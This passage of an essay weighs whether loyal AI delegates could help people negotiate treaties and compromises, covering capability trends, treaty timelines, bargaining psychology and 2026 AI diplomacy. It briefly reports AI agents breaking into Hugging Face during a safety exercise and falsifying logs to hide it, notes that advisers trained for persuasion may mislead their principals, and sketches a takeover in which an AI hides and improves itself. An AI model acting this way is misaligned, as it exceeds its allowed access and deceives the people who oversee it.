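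Another of the paper's authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice was. He also thought that losing wages would make people more vulnerable to theft or a change of government. People who lose their savings can start again if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. If nobody can earn a living, everyone is in the pensioner's position, depending on the state to protect their property or pay them an allowance.

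One reader of Kulveit's post was content with this kind of dependence and compared it to the lives of pets, which people generally treat well. But pets have no say in how people treat them, and loyal AIs were supposed to let people bargain for what they want. To keep that ability, citizens would need to get more than an allowance while their votes still count. For example, they could vote for a public fund that gives everyone a share in AI companies, which would provide an income that didn't depend on the government's generosity from year to year. They could also vote for courts and elected representatives to control the AIs in the army and police, which would make it harder for a government to take the fund away.

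## Could the institutions be built as fast as AI changes the world?

Creating a public fund or passing a law on military AI can take years, and a treaty can take longer. AI may change a great deal in that time.

### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers give AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted, and rate each task by how long it took the people. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on an older set of tasks. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth in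 a year.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which he couldn't test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results also depend more on the choice of analysis as fewer tasks remain that models can't do.

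*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse when a task called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work also seems harder for AI than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. After he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if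 AI improved as fast at real work as on the tests, its performance at real work would be only 20 months behind. But Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly at real work, which would give institutions more time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is less reassuring. OpenAI's agents still fail more often than they succeed on research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, but they improved a lot between March and October. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

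Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

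Some people who worry about AI now think very little time is left. Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, reports that most people in his field still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

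### How long treaties and laws take

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is probably the closest precedent for an agreement on AI. Ireland proposed the idea at the United Nations in 1958. The United States presented a first draft in August 1965, the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992.

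The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast treaty. Formal talks began in December 1986, governments signed it in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and expected substitutes to become available. Even so, governments had been working on a broader ozone agreement since 1982.

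The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still debating the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review reported that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earliest of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

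The table compares these periods with a four-month doubling time. The last column is only for comparing speeds, since nobody knows whether the AI trend will last that long.

| | From first draft or formal talks to a deal | From the deal to entry into force | Total | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 34.5 months | 20 months | 54.5 months | 14 |
| Montreal Protocol | 9.5 months | 15.5 months | 25 months | 6 |
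| EU AI Act | 31.5 months | 8 months | 39.5 months | 10 |

If AI delegates had negotiated the Montreal Protocol in an afternoon, governments would still have needed 15 months to ratify it and bring it into force. The AI Act's longest wait comes after entry into force. But the EU passed the postponement in eight months, so a legislature can move faster when it has a deadline and the change is simple.

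### What AI can speed up

AI could do much of the work of negotiating and monitoring an agreement far faster than people can. It could draft the text, translate it into the EU's 24 official languages, search for terms that every government would accept, and use satellite images and company records to check whether the parties were keeping their promises. It might also have helped write the AI Act's missing standards, though companies and regulators would still have had to agree on them.

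Other steps depend on people or on physical construction. Elections may be four years apart, and a parliament may refuse to ratify a treaty at all. In 1999 the United States Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it has never entered into force. The treaty's worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories also took decades to build.

Trust is also slow to build because one side learns whether the other keeps its word by watching what it does when it could gain by cheating. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found that it had been running a secret weapons programme. Governments agreed on stronger inspections in 1997. A capable AI might have discovered the programme sooner, but it would have needed access to the right buildings.

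Suppose an agreement would normally take ten years, and AI can make 80% of the process 20 times faster. Those eight years shrink to about five months, but the other two years don't change, so the whole process takes 2.4 years. If the trend held, the length of the jobs AI can do would double about seven times in that period, from two days when the talks began to a year by the time the agreement was in force.

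| Part of the process that runs 20 times faster | Total time, instead of ten years | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.25 years | 16 |
| 80% | 2.4 years | 7 |
| 95% | about 1 year | 3 |
| 100% | 6 months | 1.5 |

Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Once AI has sped up most of the work, speeding up that work further hardly helps. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the process would still take two years. Halving the slow part, perhaps by holding ratification votes sooner, would help far more, cutting the total from 2.4 years to 1.4.

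The same law applies to AI's effects on the world. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models, so people remain central to its research. Factories still have to be built, and medicines still have to go through trials. So society won't necessarily change as fast as time horizons grow, and institutions may have longer than the table implies. This is less reassuring for dangers that involve few slow steps, such as attacks on computer systems.

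### Reasons to think there is enough time

One reply is that loyal AIs could design institutions as well as negotiate within them, as Kosoy suggested. They might find ways to skip the slow steps. People have sometimes done this without AI. In October 1947, 23 governments finished negotiating the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Several began applying it provisionally in January 1948, without waiting for full ratification, and the original agreement governed much of world trade on this basis until the 1990s. An AI that knew every such precedent could suggest a similar shortcut for a treaty on AI, though governments would still have to want it.

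A second reply is that only a few parties have to agree at first. Shulman thought that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and there is a good historical precedent. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Moscow on a limited ban on nuclear tests. They agreed on a text in ten days, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. The whole process took less than three months, which is shorter than the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double.

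The three governments that negotiated the 1963 test ban had already spent years on failed talks, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had recently frightened them. They also left out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections. Other countries could detect most explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, so nobody had to let foreign inspectors in. An AI training run is more like an underground test, because outsiders may be able to see the data centre but not what the company is doing inside it. A few governments could therefore agree quickly on what they can already verify, but much more slowly on the rest.

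The parties could also make a temporary agreement to buy time for a better one. From late 1958, the same three powers stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated, without a binding treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A pause of that length would be very valuable if it held back dangerous AI development while people worked on verification. It would be less valuable if the parties used it to prepare in secret, as Birch might if Ash could see only its public releases. A temporary deal also makes people less likely to commit themselves permanently to terms they later regret.

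### When the help comes too late

These replies are weakest for the agreements that matter most. To control a race to build powerful AI, Ash and Birch have to agree during the race, so they can't rely on the powerful AI it will produce. Even Shulman, who defended loyal AI in 2021, expected the more important coordination problems to come at this early stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that people can't leave every problem to a superintelligent AI, because they will need to solve some before such an AI exists.

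The way companies train AI could make this worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically, as Newsroom America explains. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as whether a treaty will hold for twenty years. AI may therefore become very good at speeding up AI research before it becomes good at designing institutions. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgment fits this worry, although its tasks didn't include negotiating a treaty. But developers could train AI negotiators in simulated disputes, where they can score the results quickly.

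One response is to start the slow work now. Countries built most of the monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even though it wasn't in force, and governments could likewise prepare to inspect data centres before they agree on what to forbid. Practising early would help people find out which inspections they can trust. Governments could also draft agreements in advance, as Drexler proposed.

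METR's stay at Anthropic is a small example of such practice. Even with the company's invitation, the researchers needed 11 weeks to study one question. Anthropic then decided what the public could see, because it didn't want to help competitors speed up their research. Mother Jones points out that such access depends for now on company policy, though state laws and other rules on independent audits are slowly taking shape. A rival or a foreign government could rely on an inspector only if the inspector had a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw. A confidential AI auditor might protect the company's trade secrets, but it would have to be ready before anyone needed it.

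### When loyal AI spreads first

Delay is more dangerous if the number of people with powerful AI keeps growing. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that humanity could make every AI obey its owner and still be destroyed, though he wrote that he was looking for someone to convince him he was wrong.

Herd expects that the first AIs able to do everything people can will follow orders, because this seems easier to achieve than giving an AI good values, and because the people in charge like power. In theory, their owners could use them to stop everyone else from building similar AIs. But if AI develops fairly gradually, this would mean sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring the whole world. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try. Others would then build similar AIs, and many of these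 could improve themselves. Eventually someone might order an AI to hide, build its own factories, make itself more capable and take over. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, with more and more players.

The risk of such an attack rises with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of ordering one in any year, and the owners decide independently. With five owners, the chance of a year without an attack is 95%. With 100 owners it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. The number of owners could also grow during negotiations. If it doubled every year, talks that lasted 2.4 years would begin with five owners and end with about 26.

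One commenter on Herd's post pointed out that if attacking first works, the first owner could also have stopped AI from spreading to everyone else. Herd answered that such an act could succeed and still be difficult. The owners might put it off until it had become bloodier, or the worst person might be the one to do it. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. If defenders can survive a first strike, they can threaten to retaliate, and having more owners might even help, because an aggressor would have to fight all the others. The calculation above assumes that owners decide independently, which would then no longer be true.

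One commenter pointed out that every owner of a loyal AI would have superhuman advice. If a race to strike first would obviously end in disaster and a cooperative plan was available, the AIs should tell their owners so. This advice would probably stop most governments from striking first. But Herd's scenario requires only one owner who is reckless or believes someone else is about to attack. A loyal AI would warn such a person and might then carry out the order to attack.

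Nuclear weapons are the most hopeful precedent. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Five had them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and only nine have them today. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing these takes large, specialised facilities, whereas a trained AI model is a computer file that people can copy or steal. Training the most advanced models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so governments may find it easier to control who trains them than who runs them.

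Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of governments controlling such AIs, but surviving indefinitely would require the AIs to find ways to cooperate that nobody has yet thought of. He mainly hopes that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger. They could then declare a worldwide halt to further development, share the benefits so that other governments agree, and use their own AIs to enforce the halt.

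This plan conflicts with the hope of giving everyone a loyal AI. Krier and Greenblatt want as many people as possible to have capable AI, while the danger Herd describes grows with every additional owner. The two goals could be compatible if everyone had a delegate that was good at negotiating but couldn't design weapons or improve itself, and a few governments kept the more dangerous systems under a treaty. Ordinary people would then depend on those governments to keep their promises, because the governments' AIs would be much more powerful than theirs.

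### The order of events the argument needs

Many agreements have no such deadline. If Krier's street takes ten years to put a price on diesel fumes, the residents breathe worse air for longer, but they can still make the deal. An agreement has to come early when delay could let someone take over, or do harm that nobody can undo. For those cases, the argument needs events to happen in roughly this order:

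1. A few governments and companies agree on temporary limits on the most dangerous AI systems and on who can have them.
2. They become able to check each other's compliance before anyone can win by cheating.
3. AIs become both loyal and good at designing institutions before the limits break down.
4. People use these AIs to build wider and more lasting institutions while they still have votes, property or work to bargain with.

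People would have to take the first step mostly by themselves, with help from AIs that can draft and translate but don't yet have good judgment. Loyal AI therefore can't replace diplomacy at the start, though it could make the later steps much easier. If AI became good at negotiation and verification before it became dangerous, it could help with the first step too, and the slower progress Naam describes would leave more time for that.

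AI developers have some influence over which AI abilities come first. They could put more effort into training AIs to mediate disputes and check compliance, and less into automating their own research. But a company gains more from an AI that helps build its next model than from one that drafts treaties, so competition pushes developers to automate research first.

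## Would people authorise the compromises their AIs find?

Even if AIs find a good agreement in time, it has no effect until the people they represent accept it. Those people have to decide how much authority to give their AIs, and they may reject a deal that would serve them well.

### How wide to make the mandate

The doctor could easily approve one contract about the confectioner's machines. But on a street like Krier's, her delegate might make 200 small deals a day over fumes, noise and parking. If each took 30 seconds to approve, she would spend 100 minutes a day on them. If she let the delegate accept any deal that cost her up to £1, she could lose £200 a day on terms she had never seen.

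A daily limit of £5 would fix that, because money is easy to add up. Other terms are harder to limit in advance. The delegate might get her a quieter street by telling a delivery company when she is at home, and she may never have considered whether she minds sharing that. Even a delegate that predicted her answers correctly 99% of the time would get two deals a day wrong. It could consult her only when it was unsure, but it would then have to be good at noticing when it might be wrong.

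People already agree to many things without reading them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that demanded their first-born child as payment. An AI that read the terms and told its user about such clauses would be an improvement, even if it had a very broad mandate.

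Companies and governments face the same choice with more at stake. Suppose the AIs of Ash and Birch can exchange drafts every minute, but each new concession needs approval from a board that meets once a month, so six concessions take six months. Companies that let their AIs make concessions without asking the board could finish the same day. Competition therefore pushes boards to give their AIs broader mandates, just as it pushed the boards in Critch's story to drop their check-ins.

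In 1974, the United States Congress adopted a middle way for trade talks, called the "fast track" procedure. Congress sets the aims beforehand, leaves the details to the negotiators, and then votes yes or no on the whole agreement without amending it. People could likewise set aims for their AI delegates at the start and vote on whole packages at the end. This would save most of the time that repeated approvals take, but the final vote could still fail.

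### Leaders who need approval at home

Robert Strauss, who negotiated a large trade agreement for the United States in the late 1970s, said he spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and members of Congress as with foreign governments. Putnam (1988) quotes him in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* and describes such diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader needs terms that both the other government and enough people at home will accept.

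Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam argues that they could do so only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant in public and let the others push him into it. American officials sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on the United States.

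An AI adviser might be very good at finding such packages, because it could compare the aims of dozens of factions in several countries. But the Bonn deal also relied on some pretence. If Schmidt's opponents had had loyal AIs that recognised that his reluctance was feigned, they might have organised against him in time, even with his own AI working for the deal.

Leaders can also exploit disapproval at home. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who is not free to make concessions can often get better terms. In Fearon's example, any division that gives state A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. If A's parliament forbids its delegate to accept less than 65, B may have to concede 65. But if B's parliament also forbids its delegate to concede more than 55, there is no division that both delegates are allowed to sign. A loyal AI adviser might even recommend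 such a limit if it thought the other parliament would not set one.

Leaders sometimes want a deal but think the public won't accept it. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) recalls that Israel's prime minister Ehud Barak backed away from an agreement with Syria in late 1999, reportedly because he needed time to prepare his people for it. At Camp David, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat reportedly refused to give way over East Jerusalem, saying "I do not have a mandate to compromise."

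Cavatorta and colleagues surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in the spring of 2022 to find out what peace deals the two publics would accept. They described eight possible changes, on matters such as settlements, prisoners, water and freedom of movement. A deal could include or omit each change, which gave 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of these deals and then placed the existing situation in the ranking. From these rankings the researchers estimated how much each public valued each change, and found that both publics preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the existing situation.

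AIs could run surveys like this continuously and show leaders which compromises have support, which would help leaders who misjudge the public. If the public really does object, a loyal AI should not try to get around that objection, because the government is supposed to represent its citizens.

The 55 deals may also overstate how much agreement there was. They beat the existing situation only on average, so a large minority may still have hated them. Cavatorta and colleagues found that exposure to violence made Israelis less willing to compromise, and they did the survey before the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed. Their method also assumes people will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another, which many people refuse to do.

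### When the other side proposed it

People judge a proposal partly by who made it. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports experiments in which Israelis rated peace proposals attributed to different authors. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower if they thought it was Palestinian. In another experiment, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan lower when it was attributed to the other side. People can also mark down a proposal from their own government. Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for Israel and good for its adversaries, while Jewish "doves" didn't.

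In an earlier American study, the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross asked passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was balanced or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed strategy experts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

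Valuing a proposal less because an opponent made it, which is called reactive devaluation, can be reasonable. If you don't understand a treaty's details, an enemy's enthusiasm for it is a reason for suspicion. But someone with a competent adviser doesn't have to judge the treaty by who proposed it. The adviser can work through the terms and explain what the other side gains and whether the person it serves gains too. Most people want to judge a treaty by how it would affect them, and a loyal adviser would help them do that.

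An AI mediator could also help by making the proposal itself. In the nuclear study, attributing the proposal to neutral experts instead of Gorbachev recovered 36 of the 46 percentage points lost. An AI would get the same benefit only if both sides considered it neutral, and Chinese officials may not consider a mediator built in California neutral.

*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed. They thought less of it if the report said that the Palestinians had accepted it. An announcement that both sides' AIs had found an excellent compromise might therefore make people on each side wonder what they had given away.

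### What people won't sell

Some people refuse a compromise because they consider the thing at stake sacred. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Among the settlers, 46% believed that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however much their people might gain by it. A large majority of the refugees felt the same about the refugees' right of return, and just over half of the students felt the same about both that right and Jerusalem.

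Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One contained only the painful compromise, another added money or some other material benefit, and another added a symbolic concession by the other side. These are some of the deals:

| Participants | Compromise | Added money | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
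| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefits reduced opposition among people who disliked the compromise but didn't consider the issue sacred, as an economist would expect. Among those who did consider it sacred, the same benefits increased anger and support for violent resistance. A symbolic concession instead roughly halved the odds that these students would express intense anger and disgust. If 20% of them would otherwise have been that angry, the concession would reduce that to about 11%. Among the settlers, it cut the odds of intense support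 for violence by three quarters.

The deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, so a less angry participant might still have voted no. But people close to the conflict said similar things. In 2006 a spokesman for the Hamas government said that Israel would have to apologise for 1948 before they could discuss the right of return. A retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

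This is a serious problem for an AI that looks for agreements by putting prices on things. A delegate that responded to refusals by raising its offer would make matters worse each time. One reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site doubted that AI delegates would solve the problem even in ordinary life. The reader wrote that much of the pricing Krier describes is already possible, and "humans *hate* it."

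A loyal AI adviser shouldn't try to talk the person it serves out of a sacred value, because that person wants the land or the holy city not to be for sale. The adviser can still look for exchanges that respect this, such as an apology from each side. It can also ask how firm the refusal is. Some psychologists call many such values "pseudosacred", because people in laboratory studies often gave them up when the stakes were high enough. The adviser would miss some deals if it took every refusal literally, but assuming that everyone is bluffing would insult people who mean it.

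An AI can also tell the person it serves what they would lose by refusing. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that information about losses had more influence than information about gains, and that a concrete threat to Israel's democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. Other people may not change their position at all. *What Sustains Wars* quotes the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who said in a 2009 interview that he would never accept Israel's existence. A perfectly loyal AI working for him would have no compromise to offer.

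### AI as a mediator

The best-known test of whether AI can help people agree used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tried it on divisive questions in British politics. Each person in a small group wrote down an opinion, and the AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. It predicted how each person would rank the drafts and used those rankings in a simulated election to choose the best ones. The participants then criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it.

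The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. On a question that split people evenly, that is like four people in every hundred changing sides. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results.

That effect is real but small, and Tessler and colleagues measured it straight after the discussion. The participants also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Agreeing on a paragraph about immigration is much easier than accepting a treaty that forces your family to move.

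In *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (2025), Andrew Konya and colleagues applied similar methods to a real conflict. About 138 people took part in a series of online dialogues from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, and language models helped draft joint statements. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported the final statements, which included demands to world leaders. This is impressive, but the participants already worked for peace, and the 46% of settlers who would never give up land would have been much harder to bring to agreement.

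Experiments on persuasion give a better idea of how long such changes last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Changes in political opinion seem to fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When they followed up after one month, only 36% to 42% of the original change remained.

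A treaty can take longer than that to ratify, so an adviser might have to convince its principal more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made AIs more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A developer who rewarded advisers for getting deals approved could therefore end up with advisers that mislead the people they serve. A loyal adviser would have to accept that its principal may refuse a deal even after hearing the full case for it.

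### The warnings of 2026

Shulman predicted in 2021 that leaders with honest warnings of a catastrophe would act together to prevent it. Leaders had plenty of warnings in 2026, but from people rather than AI advisers. Staff at AI companies published an open letter in July. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites reports that, in the same month, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

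In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments to cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay's aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own initiative.

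So two rivals publicly endorsed a competitor's idea, even though reactive devaluation might have stopped them. But a company can let in evaluators on its own without falling far behind. Slowing down is the part that needs an agreement, and these exchanges didn't produce one.

President Trump didn't want to slow AI development either. When he and China's president Xi Jinping agreed in September to alert each other to AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September he signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg among them.

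The accord is one page long and voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. None of this limits how fast a company can develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

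Under such an accord, Ash and Birch would each promise to be careful and choose their own examiner, but neither would lose a deposit for being fast. The auditors could still become useful later, since the accord allows later laws to include its measures, and a binding agreement would need people who know how to inspect AI companies. The government also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

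The talks with China went a little further. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would broaden a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

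Even the alert channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both countries expect to do well in the race, they won't give up much to end it.

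Putnam's two-level game explains part of this too. Days before the November summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on the technology China needs for AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the new measures to divisions within the American administration. Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. One consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI, and could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office and a limit on AI would have to last longer.

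By late November, the warnings had led to talks, a channel for alerts and some promises, but no limit that would make either country or any company give up its place in the race. That counts against the idea that leaders will coordinate as soon as someone warns them. But it was still early, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months just to agree on a hotline.

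The year is an imperfect test of Shulman's prediction, because he imagined leaders with advisers they had good reason to trust. Amodei sells AI, and a government could reasonably wonder whether a slower race would benefit his company. A loyal AI adviser with a long record of being right might be harder to dismiss. But it would have to tell Trump, truthfully, that the United States could lose its lead by slowing down alone. Like the advisers of Ash and Birch, it could recommend care only if it could also offer a way to verify that the other side was being careful.

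Climate change is a better test of trusted advice. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and approve the summaries of its reports line by line, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since its first report in 1990. Warnings about the ozone layer worked much better, partly because substitute chemicals were in prospect. AI advisers might therefore achieve more by making a compromise less burdensome, for example with inspections that reveal no trade secrets, than by repeating a warning leaders have already heard.

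## Is an outcome that everyone agreed to a good outcome?

Suppose people authorise the compromises their AIs find, and everyone keeps to them. The result could be efficient, meaning that no party could gain without another losing, and still be terrible. A world where one person owned everything and wanted to keep it would be efficient, because nobody else could gain without that person losing. Efficiency also doesn't measure how outsiders fare or whether the parties want anything worthwhile.

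Some philosophers nevertheless think that bargaining could lead to very good outcomes, even if only a few of the people bargaining are trying to do good.

### Trading on moral differences

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses trade that is possible only because people have different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if Paul stops eating meat. Paul's small sacrifice raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

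Even direct opponents can trade. If Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, their donations will roughly cancel out. Both would rather see Oxfam get the $2,000.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which AI might make easier to check. She also has to trust that he wasn't going to become a vegetarian anyway, because then she would be paying for nothing. A contract can't establish what he would have done otherwise, and a delegate loyal to Paul would have no reason to tell her.

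### What a minority could buy

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill build on Ord's idea in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible good, and they doubt that most people will come to agree on which futures those are, even with superhuman advice. People today agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both help with almost any goal. With much better technology, people could pursue their final goals directly, and a world designed for pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy people's preferences.

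So they put more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who want to do whatever is best and are willing to change their minds about what that is. These people could trade with everyone else. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread as much joy as possible. The environmentalists could control the Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies.

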